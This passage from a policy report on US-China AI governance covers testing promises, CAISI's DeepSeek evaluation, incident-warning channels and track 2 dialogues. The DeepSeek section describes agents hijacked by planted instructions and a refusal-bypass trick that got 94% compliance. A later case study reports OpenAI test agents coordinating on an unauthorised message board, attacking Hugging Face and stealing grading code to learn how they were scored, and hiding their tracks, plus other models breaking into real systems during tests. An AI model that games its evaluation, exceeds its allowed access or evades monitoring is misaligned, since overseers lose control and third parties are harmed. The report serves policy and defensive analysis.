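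Separate rules can look similar but differ greatly in strictness, so somebody would still have to compare the tests. A Chinese company might pass by refusing 95% of questions that anyone could find in the standard's own examples, while an American company might write its own assessment and judge its model acceptable.

EU rules could bring the two sides closer without a bilateral deal and without either government accepting the other's rules. American and Chinese developers that offer very capable models in the EU have to assess the same kinds of risk and answer to the same regulator, the EU AI Office. But no Chinese company was among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice, and developers from either country can keep their best models out of the EU.

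### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight models make all three approaches harder, because a rule that applies to a developer may not apply to what other people do with its model after release. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba could test the original carefully and add every safeguard a regulator wanted, but someone else could then remove the model's refusals and publish the result under a new name, perhaps from a third country.

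So a rule would be useful before a model's weights are released, when a government could still require tests like those Tse and colleagues propose and block the release if the model was too capable. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem and think the two countries should work on it together. They don't think American negotiators should press China to publish fewer models, because they expect Beijing to see that as an attempt to weaken its industry. Such pressure would also be inconsistent with Trump's AI Action Plan, which praised the "geostrategic value" of open models.

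The same openness makes Chinese models unusually easy to check. A tester can repeat the work a year later on the same file. Because the best American models are closed, an agreement that relied on outside testing would expose China more than the United States, and Chinese negotiators would be right to point that out.

Both governments have considered steps that would change this. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. According to Fortune (2026), the discussions covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, and officials raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft as a national security offence. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to copy the American government, which had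 been working with companies to control who could use models such as Mythos. The American government was also exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

If China did keep its strongest models at home, its developers could maintain their safeguards and cut off abusers, which would help prevent misuse, but American testers would lose their best way to see what Chinese models can do. The two governments may discuss common tests just as the models that are easiest for both to test become unavailable. A US limit on commercial use would hinder testing less, if it exempted testers.

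### What CAISI found when it tested DeepSeek

CAISI has already used this access. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, a later version of R1, and V3.1) with four American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it didn't need the company's help.

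The evaluation covered several quite different things:

- **Ability.** The American models did better on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Hijacking.** The testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents that used the American models. In the simulation, they sent phishing emails and ran malware.
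- **Misuse.** When the testers used a common trick to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- **Politics.** DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

The results on hijacking and misuse are important, and an exchange on safeguards could start from them. The gap between 94% and 8% is far too big to be chance, but part of it may come from how the models were compared. Some of the American models ran on their developers' servers, possibly behind filters that a downloaded model doesn't have. That makes the comparison fair for judging what a criminal would face, but less so for judging how carefully two companies trained their models.

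The ranking by ability goes out of date quickly. A later CAISI evaluation placed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking ahead of other Chinese models but behind the leading American ones. By June 2026, according to Fortune, DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as American models from that February and March.

Chinese objections have been mostly about motives. When several governments restricted the use of DeepSeek in early 2025, China's foreign ministry said it opposed overstretching national security and politicising trade and technology. The way CAISI's report was presented made that complaint easier to repeat. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose job includes promoting American exports, said the report showed that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The report also covered political narratives alongside malware, which had a similar effect.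 An official in Beijing who might have accepted the finding on hijacked agents would have found it hard to cite the report.

The Asia Society considers CAISI's expertise indispensable to talks, but says its link to "sometimes politicized" American assessments of Chinese companies makes it an awkward counterpart. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while agencies carried out the executive order. A pause might ease tensions, but it also withholds material that Chinese testers could have examined and disputed.

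The report's underlying finding is less controversial than the report itself. According to AI Safety in China, a major Chinese think tank with links to the state tested coding models itself and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Its tests differed from CAISI's, so the result only loosely supports CAISI's numbers. But it suggests that technical staff in both countries could agree there is a problem if they didn't also have to agree on whose industry is better.

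CAISI could adapt its evaluation for that purpose by testing an American open-weight model in the same way and leaving out politics and prices. It could also send the developer its results before publishing them, then give a Chinese institute the logs and ask it to repeat the evaluation.

### What could either side check?

#### Models on the market

Promises about released models are the easiest to check. Testers can check an open-weight model by downloading it, and a closed one by buying an account and asking it questions. An account is enough to check a promise that the models on sale will refuse to help with weapons, because the version the public uses is the one that is supposed to refuse.

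A model's refusals are only limited evidence that it is safe. If a tester sends 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, the true failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1% (a rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tries). But attackers don't choose requests at random. They look for one wording that works, and others can then use it. Testers also see only the public version, not the one with fewer filters that approved customers get. Chinese testers can't openly buy accounts from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the two governments might need to arrange access for a few named testers. That would be much less sensitive than giving them an unreleased model.

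#### Tests that a company or government has declared

Suppose the US government tells China that a new closed model scored below an agreed threshold. China could ask for the methods and logs, but it couldn't rerun the test, so it would have to decide whether to trust the people who ran it.

Outside auditors could help with this, although that isn't their main purpose. From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an auditor with no financial interest in it and to let the auditor read unredacted material. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which Chinese officials will be able to read like anyone else. These reports will be better evidence than a company's own announcement, although the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and might not rerun any tests. The auditors that companies are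 hiring under the Accord could serve the same purpose if the companies published the findings, but the companies haven't promised to do so.

China has no similar audit for catastrophic risks. If it created one, American officials would ask whether a Chinese auditor could publish damaging findings about a leading Chinese company. Chinese officials might ask the same about an American auditor whose other clients work for the Pentagon. An auditor from a third country, perhaps Singapore, would be easier for both to accept, but neither government is likely to give it much access.

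#### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company may use its strongest model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. Large developers in California have to send the state's emergency office a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Foreign governments don't see those summaries. China's interim measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

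From outside, a rival would have to rely on spies, leaks and insiders who object to their employer's actions. Illinois protects employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger, which makes American promises a little more believable because someone is more likely to reveal a breach. But those employees would normally tell American officials, not Chinese ones.

#### What governments do themselves

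Neither country's rules for developers cover the government's own use of AI. The American definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the Chinese registration rules apply only to services for the public. Sun Chenghao writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that nuclear and other strategic systems are too sensitive for much mutual openness in the near term, and that verification is another difficulty. He recommends building on agreed principles in military matters and pursuing practical cooperation elsewhere.

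This seems right, since a breach would be as hard to see from outside as one in cyber operations. For state use of AI, each government can publish its policy and explain how it trains its people to follow it. The other side then has to judge whether that policy makes sense for the government that adopted it.

#### Proposals for misuse and proposals for training

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements concerns a different kind of promise, a limit on how large a model anyone may train. In Yonadav Shavit's well-known 2023 proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, specialised chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would sample the chips, and the developer would have to show that the fingerprints fit its declared training run. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were, so such plans usually include a register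 of large data centres. The researchers' draft treaty against premature superintelligence depends on similar checks.

They could work because large training runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ calculations would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

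To finish in 100 days, a company would need about 29,000 chips, which would use roughly 40 megawatts of electricity. It would need fewer newer chips, but it would still need a large industrial site with suppliers, staff and a power connection.

Misuse needs nothing like that. Someone who wants help with a weapon can run a strong open-weight model on a single server for an afternoon. Counting chips therefore does little for the promises that the United States and China are most likely to make to each other:

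| Method | Promise to prevent misuse | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| Download and test released models | Useful for open-weight models | Weak, since ability is a poor guide to the size of the training run |
| Buy accounts and test closed models | Useful for the public version's refusals | No use |
| Place test orders with DNA suppliers | Useful for checking whether they screen | No use |
| Outside audits and test logs | Useful if the other side trusts the auditor | Useful in part |
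| Register chips and inspect data centres | Very little use | Useful |
| Fingerprints recorded during training | Very little use | Useful, but developers would need suitable chips |
| Insiders and intelligence | Useful, but unpredictable | Useful, but unpredictable |

The methods in the upper half of the table are cheap, and most need little or no permission from the other government, which makes an early agreement on misuse easier. A deal to slow down AI development, which the Center for American Progress suggests discussing, would also need the methods in the lower half. Each government would have to let foreign inspectors into the most valuable buildings in its AI industry, or find technology that made the visits unnecessary.

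## When should one government warn the other of an AI incident?

A government should warn another when an AI system under its jurisdiction might harm the other country or do something there that looks like an attack. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to open in September 2026 is meant for such warnings. It needs no foreign inspectors, because the sender volunteers the information and the receiver can compare it with activity on its own networks.

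In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to start a conflict by accident. It is not arms control, because it would not slow either country's AI development and has no means of enforcement.

### What the agreement leaves open

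The two governments have still not said which events call for a warning, who will run the channel, what a message should contain or what the receiver must do. Bessent's descriptions, such as "serious" incidents, leave the sender to decide what qualifies. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

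China's Commerce Ministry places the September talks on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations and expects to handle the follow-up there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials can arrange the next meeting, but a warning may arrive at any hour. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government could have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The warning channel therefore needs people on duty day and night who can understand a technical message and reach the leadership quickly.

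### How older warning systems worked and failed

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each would also report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they created such a risk. For urgent messages they would mainly use the hotline they had opened in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

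The 1971 trigger was well chosen because it depended on whether an event could start a war and covered events that nobody could yet explain. The hotline was also good because it carried text instead of voice, which gave each side time to translate and think, and because operators tested it every hour. Washington and Moscow used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks, an American security publication.

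They did not always warn each other, though. On 9 November 1979, a training program loaded by mistake made American screens show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers recognised the error within minutes, but Washington does not appear to have told Moscow. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter days later, after newspapers had reported the alarm. Governments dislike admitting that their systems have failed, and they would have to do so to warn another government about a runaway AI model.

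The next precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both the United States and China have joined. Governments adopted it five months after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government had announced the accident only on the evening of the 28th, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Under the convention, a country must notify any others that a release of radiation might seriously affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It sends the time, place and nature of the accident at once, and the cause, measurements and likely course as it learns them. Every member names a contact point, and the IAEA runs regular exercises to check that the contact points answer.

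Radiation is hard to hide, which helps the convention work. But the country that had the accident is the first to judge whether the release is significant. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government reported one. An AI incident is easier to conceal, since a victim's records may show a break-in but not whether a spy or a malfunctioning AI agent was responsible.

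Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, point out that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Calls on a separate hotline between the two capitals went unanswered after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. Kimmel recounts that when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the defence line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said that the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for talks, so Beijing was probably refusing the call in protest rather than having trouble with the equipment.

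China does give some warnings. In September 2024 it notified the United States before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed this. The notification was a brief message about China's own planned action, and it didn't require a minister to appear friendly in a phone call. An AI channel is more likely to work if it asks for similar messages.

### The proposed design, step by step

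The most detailed public design for incident warnings comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Elmgren and Koh published provisional recommendations there after the Beijing summit in May. A later IAPS report, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* by Godek and Elmgren, proposes making the warnings part of a larger standing dialogue.

Governments first need to decide what should trigger a warning. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. They would also handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels, because a government that has just ordered an attack will not use an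 incident channel to explain it.

One of their examples is the theft of a frontier model's weights by a non-state group. Such a theft would endanger both countries, but the warning would be awkward to send. If Washington told Beijing that criminals were passing around the weights of an unreleased American model, Chinese intelligence officers would have a strong reason to look for a copy. The United States would probably wait until the weights had spread so widely that secrecy no longer mattered, and by then the warning would be much less useful.

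The second step is to choose contact points. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes disrupt contact between militaries more easily. On the American side, they suggest the State Department, with technical support from CAISI. The State Department already hosts the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. An AI centre could have a deputy from CAISI instead. On the Chinese side, they suggest either the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China together, or the Cyberspace Administration as sole lead. The Cyberspace Administration is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and they think it should take part as a state body.

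The trade ministry, which now speaks for the talks in Beijing, is not one of these agencies. This need not be a serious problem if senior trade officials supervise the dialogue while a technical office answers the messages. But requiring every warning to go through the trade team first would be a serious problem, particularly during a tariff dispute.

The third step is to agree on what a message contains. Elmgren and Koh would restrict it to technical facts and leave out accusations, intelligence and arguments about AI policy. They propose a common template, which could draw on existing classifications such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. They call a message a "notification" instead of a "report" to show that it is voluntary. Making it voluntary may help to persuade both governments to take part, but it also means neither breaks a promise by staying silent.

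Godek and Elmgren propose consultation and a review after each incident. A coordinating group would have subgroups that include technical officials, people from industry, and civilian and military cybersecurity staff. Industry's involvement matters because company employees will usually be the first to understand what went wrong. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, considers the private sector a key element missing from the American proposal. The governments could also give the one receiving a warning small duties, such as acknowledging it within 30 minutes and passing the technical details to the victim. Without an acknowledgement, the sender can't tell whether anyone has read the warning.

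Last, the two sides have to practise. Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges about minor matters so that the staff know each other before a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit in the United States, similarly argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". IST's separate CATALINK project aims to build a communications system resilient enough to keep working during a crisis. A useful exercise would be for both offices to write the messages they would send about the same invented incident, then compare them to see whether they mean the same thing by words such as "contained".

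Godek and Elmgren take the 1998 maritime safety agreement between the US and Chinese militaries as evidence that the two governments can sustain regular talks on a narrow subject, but the evidence is mixed. The meetings have lasted for decades, but China cancelled them in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. Regular meetings make a channel more useful in ordinary years, but they don't guarantee it will survive a crisis over Taiwan.

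### If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI reported that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code, and it called the break-in a "warning shot".

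Other tests went wrong in similar ways. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, which made it a cross-border incident involving an American model. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

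If the OpenAI agents had instead broken into ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese platform for sharing models, its security staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from American computers. The real agents also tried to cover their tracks, according to a Straits Times headline about the investigations. Chinese officials could reasonably have suspected the NSA.

This event would probably not meet the definition that Elmgren and Koh propose, since it endangers nobody's life and a few dozen engineers could likely deal with it. But a government might misread it. The 1971 agreement suggests a better trigger: a government should warn the other if an AI system in its country has entered or disrupted computers in the other country without permission, and that country's government could reasonably take this for a state attack. That would cover the break-in at ModelScope even if the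 agents did no damage.

The US government can't warn anyone until OpenAI tells it what has happened. California's rule gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents, which would be far too slow, and it may not have covered a break-in that injured nobody. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within four hours. The Chinese government could therefore easily learn of the attack first, and the channel should let it ask whether the attack came from the American side. The 1971 agreement allowed either side to request information about an unexplained event.

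If OpenAI did call the US government promptly, a reasonable sequence might look like this (the times are only for illustration):

| Time after OpenAI notices | What Washington should send | What it would prefer not to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Agents from an American company's test have entered a Chinese platform. No US agency ordered this. The company is trying to stop them. The message lists the internet addresses they are using. | How little the company knows about its own agents |
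| 6 hours | Whether the agents have stopped, which files and accounts they reached, and what they may have left behind | The software flaw they used, if nobody has repaired it |
| 2 days | Corrections to the earlier messages, and any other Chinese systems involved | How the company monitors its models |
| 30 days | A written account of the cause and the changes the company has made | The test tasks and the full abilities of an unreleased model |

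A government should send its first warning even though parts of it may turn out to be wrong. It should mark each statement as confirmed or unconfirmed, because a false assurance that the AI agents had stopped would make the other government distrust its next message.

The software flaw is the hardest item to withhold, because ModelScope needs to know about it to keep other intruders out. But if the flaw is in ModelScope's own product, the company would have to report it to the industry ministry, and Chinese intelligence might learn of it too. One solution is to tell the maker of the faulty software first and send Beijing temporary instructions for blocking the attack. That might delay a full explanation by several days.

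The Chinese government would have its own reasons to be careful, because a complete reply would reveal which parts of the platform the agents had reached, how quickly Chinese defenders had noticed them and perhaps which government bodies stored models there. The government could instead confirm only that the listed addresses matched what it had seen, and say whether the attack had stopped. That would be enough to show the American side that its warning had reached the right people.

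OpenAI's lawyers might also delay a warning. California sued the company in November over the real attack, so they would worry that a court might later treat any early statement as an admission. The governments could agree that a first notification admits no fault, though they would need domestic law to make that effective in court.

If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American platform, the company might fear losing its American customers. The two countries already treat flaws in each other's models as reasons for restrictions. A commentary from CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University, says that China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. Companies will be slow to report a problem voluntarily if they expect the other government to respond with a ban.

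### False alarms, spying and silence

A channel can fail because it carries too many messages. Suppose each country has 100 minor test escapes a year and one that might look like an attack. If every escape produces an urgent call, the duty officer will soon stop treating the calls as urgent. The governments could put the minor cases in a monthly list and reserve urgent calls for events that meet the stricter trigger. The list would also provide the routine traffic that Elmgren and Koh want. Some urgent warnings would still be mistaken. A mistaken warning about one's own agents does little harm in calm times, but it is riskier during a military crisis, when "our AI may be inside your power grid" could sound like a threat.

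The second worry is that each side will use the channel to spy. A warning reveals what a model can do and how well its owner can monitor it, and a government could ask innocent-sounding questions to learn more. The two governments can prevent most of this by keeping messages short and limiting them to facts that the victim can already see or will need within hours, so the risk of spying doesn't justify going without a channel.

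A government could also order a real cyberattack and then use the channel to blame a runaway agent, and this danger is harder to remove. A warning deserves more weight if it arrives before the receiver has found the intruder, or if it contains enough detail to stop the attack. An excuse sent three days after discovery deserves very little weight. Even a prompt and detailed warning could be part of a deception, so the receiver still has to investigate, but the warning gives it a possible explanation to check before it retaliates.

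China might also demand concessions for taking part, as it has in earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to be about equally worried. They see signs of such worry in China, whose 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that both sides must acknowledge shared vulnerabilities for the channel to work, but don't need to trust each other first. That seems right for accidents that frighten both countries, but in a given incident one will usually be the victim and the other embarrassed.

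The most serious objection is that Beijing may not answer when it matters, though good design can reduce the damage. A written message is still useful if nobody replies, because Chinese officials can read the addresses and block the agents without appearing to cooperate. Civilian staff may also keep working when the military lines go unanswered, although no arrangement can force a government to send a warning. The two offices could exchange daily test messages that require an acknowledgement. If the replies stopped during a trade dispute, Washington would at least learn, before it had an urgent warning to send, that it couldn't rely on the channel.

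## What do unofficial and semi-official dialogues contribute?

American and Chinese experts were discussing AI accidents years before their governments agreed to warn each other about them. In one exercise, an algorithm's mistake causes a fictional country's AI weapon to hit another country's plane and kill the pilot. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior American official says the players soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner could show how carefully it had tested the system. According to the official, the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants, who had wanted to discuss broad principles, to go into detail.

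Track 2 and track 1.5 talks cannot commit a government, so they matter to official talks only if they give governments ideas or information they would not otherwise have had.

### From a private meeting to an official text

Usually a think tank or university on each side convenes the talks and a foundation pays for them. The longest-running dialogue on AI and security began after staff of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister at a conference at Tsinghua University in July 2019. The first round took place that October. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, supports the dialogue. Participants recounted this history at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

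Some of the funding for these dialogues comes from the Chinese side. In December 2025, the China-United States Exchange Foundation supported a Beijing dialogue on nuclear security and AI, organised by a Chinese think tank and a British mediation group (CUSEF, 2025). The foundation's president moderated several panels. Its founder, Tung Chee-hwa, was for many years a vice-chairman of China's top political advisory body, so an American participant might reasonably ask who chose the questions for discussion.

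Most groups meet off the record. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing about their talks for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, thinks this reduced the pressure on participants, and that dinners and side conversations did a lot to build trust. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos explaining how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole considers these memos among the most useful things the group did. If each side believes the other doesn't understand the dangers, both have a reason to deploy weapons before they are ready.

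People in private dialogues can still reveal too much to each other. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that participants could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or accidentally disclose what their own country's systems can do. Comparing definitions carries little risk of either, which is one reason so many dialogues begin with it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop that the American and Chinese sides had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote their definitions down. For example, where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might say "platform".

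Participants then have to get their ideas to officials. Before a round in Thailand in May 2024, the American team met officials from the Pentagon's policy and technology offices and planned to see them again afterwards. Former officials also talk to their old colleagues or, as one put it, "debrief over a beer". Others publish their advice, as Webster and Hass did in *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*.

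Experts in the Thailand series proposed a standard for investigating accidents with AI weapons, so that a country would not put a weapon back into service until it had found and repaired the fault. They could test the wording on an imaginary accident and then take it to officials, who would tell them which phrases their ministry could never accept. If officials found the revised text acceptable, one of them might put a sentence from it into a minister's briefing, and the two governments would then negotiate wording of their own. The idea could be dropped at any of these stages. If it got through them all, outsiders would probably find it hard to tell who had thought of it.

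### The main forums

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight unofficial and semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of them mainly about frontier safety. Participants were mostly foreign policy and military experts, with few scientists, company staff or biosecurity specialists. By September 2026, Concordia AI's count had risen to 12, according to Kimmel, the former American diplomat whose survey of experts was cited earlier on cyber misuse.

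Kimmel describes all 12 dialogues as track 2, but Concordia's 2024 total included both track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues. A column in Jewish World Review refers to a dozen "discussions" since 2023. These must be series of talks rather than single meetings, because Brookings and Tsinghua alone had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

The four forums below differ a good deal in who attends:

| Forum | Track | Participants | Published results |
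|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua, since 2019 | 2 | Former officials, security scholars and AI experts | Three reports on terminology, and each side's own research |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), since 2023 | 2 | Leading AI scientists, with some policy experts and company staff | Joint statements, including proposed red lines |
| Digital economy dialogue, run by the China-U.S. Green Fund with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | 2 | Former officials, academics, and people from think tanks and industry | Joint recommendations to both governments |
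| Asia Society and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party, since 2023 | 1.5 | Officials, scholars and business people | Summaries of the meetings |

#### Brookings and Tsinghua

Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, has led the American delegation. Between 20 and 30 experts contribute on the Chinese side, though they don't all attend each round. The two teams published their first joint glossary in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, a co-author, says that for terms such as "meaningful human control" they tried to agree on a definition and to find out why the two sides understood the term differently.

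The teams also play war games, sometimes with Americans and Chinese on the same side. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the games, avoids making it obvious which country has had the accident. Both delegations have proposed scenarios, and Schneider thinks their choices show what each side fears most.

This dialogue has continued under three American administrations, while the governments held no formal AI talks for about two years after Geneva. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that cooperation on research grew while cooperation on policy broke down. Continuity is the easiest contribution to document. When the governments wanted to talk again in 2026, some people on both sides already knew each other and had worked on the vocabulary.

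#### The scientists' dialogues

IDAIS has technical expertise that most of the other groups lack. Its conveners include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, has also been closely involved, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*.

The scientists had direct access to senior Chinese officials after their Beijing meeting in March 2024, but it is hard to show that they changed policy. China's premier, Li Qiang, had already spoken at Davos that January about red lines that AI must not cross. So the Beijing statement can't have introduced the idea to the Chinese leadership, though it defined the red lines much more specifically.

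#### Carnegie and the digital economy group

Experts from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a joint study in 2021 on cyber threats to nuclear command systems. It dealt with the risk that one side might mistake spying on those systems for preparation for an attack, a problem that AI agents could make worse. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan now contributes mainly by publishing advice on how the official talks should work.

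The digital economy group approaches AI from the commercial side. It met for the eighth time in October 2025, with semiconductors on the agenda, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

#### A track 1.5 forum

The Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department brought about 40 people together in Beijing on 25 August 2026 (Feng, 2026, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*). They discussed political trust, trade, science and AI. The day before, the American delegates had met Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body (China Daily, 2026). Few track 2 groups meet officials that senior.

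The meeting offered more access to officials than expertise on frontier AI. Feng mentions officials from Chinese departments and local governments but identifies no American agency, and the public summary contains nothing specific about frontier models, although the American delegates said that the two countries should guard against risks from AI. The governments were already planning their September talks, so the meeting probably encouraged those talks rather than adding to their content.

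### Did track 2 prepare the 2024 nuclear statement?

Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue are proudest of Biden and Xi's statement that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said in January 2025 that the experts had found they agreed on this principle before the presidents endorsed it. Forrest, the dialogue's funder, went further and said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

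The timing is consistent with the group having influenced the statement. The group had discussed AI and nuclear weapons in its earliest scenarios, and its glossary came out three months before the presidents met in Lima. Kahl had also left a senior Pentagon job only in 2023, so he knew many of the officials who would have worked on the statement.

But the US government didn't need persuading. It had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop", and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, attributes the agreement to the official talks in Geneva that month. Kimmel adds that the governments started a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

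Ryan Hass of Brookings called the Geneva talks "shambolic" on a Brookings podcast, because the two delegations had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. His account casts some doubt on Concordia's explanation, but Hass takes part in the unofficial dialogue, so he is not a neutral judge of whether it or the official talks deserve the credit.

If the unofficial talks made a difference, it was probably by influencing Beijing. The American position was already public, and in 2024 China became willing to affirm the same principle. Chinese scholars, who had discussed it with Americans for five years, could have told their officials what the Americans meant and reassured them that the wording would not restrict other military uses of AI. This is plausible, but the public evidence for it comes from the dialogue's participants and its funder. The Lima statement also leaves "human control"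 undefined, although the experts had worked on that kind of definition. The dialogue may well have made the statement easier to reach, but there is no good evidence that the dialogue was necessary.

A weaker claim comes from a participant in the Thailand talks, who told DefenseScoop that without track 2, AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023, because officials had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. Both governments had plenty of other reasons to raise AI. ChatGPT had been available for a year, and both had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks before the summit.

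### The Pugwash precedent

A Cold War example of influence is better documented. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs. In 1962, the two sides were arguing about how many foreign inspectors a ban on nuclear tests would require. That September, a group of American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested sealed, automatic stations that would record tremors and reduce the need for inspectors. In December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering to accept three such stations.

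The idea appeared in a leader's letter after about three months, but the governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections. Their 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which the stations would have monitored.

Pugwash had a well-defined technical problem and the right people to work on it. IDAIS resembles Pugwash more than the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue does, but no similar record links one of its proposals to an official offer. A commentary from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, says that experts in IDAIS and track 2 have already discussed many technical questions about misuse, and that the main obstacle is now political. The Pugwash case partly supports that view, since a clever technical answer did not settle the political argument over inspectors.

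### What thirteen experts told Jay Kimmel

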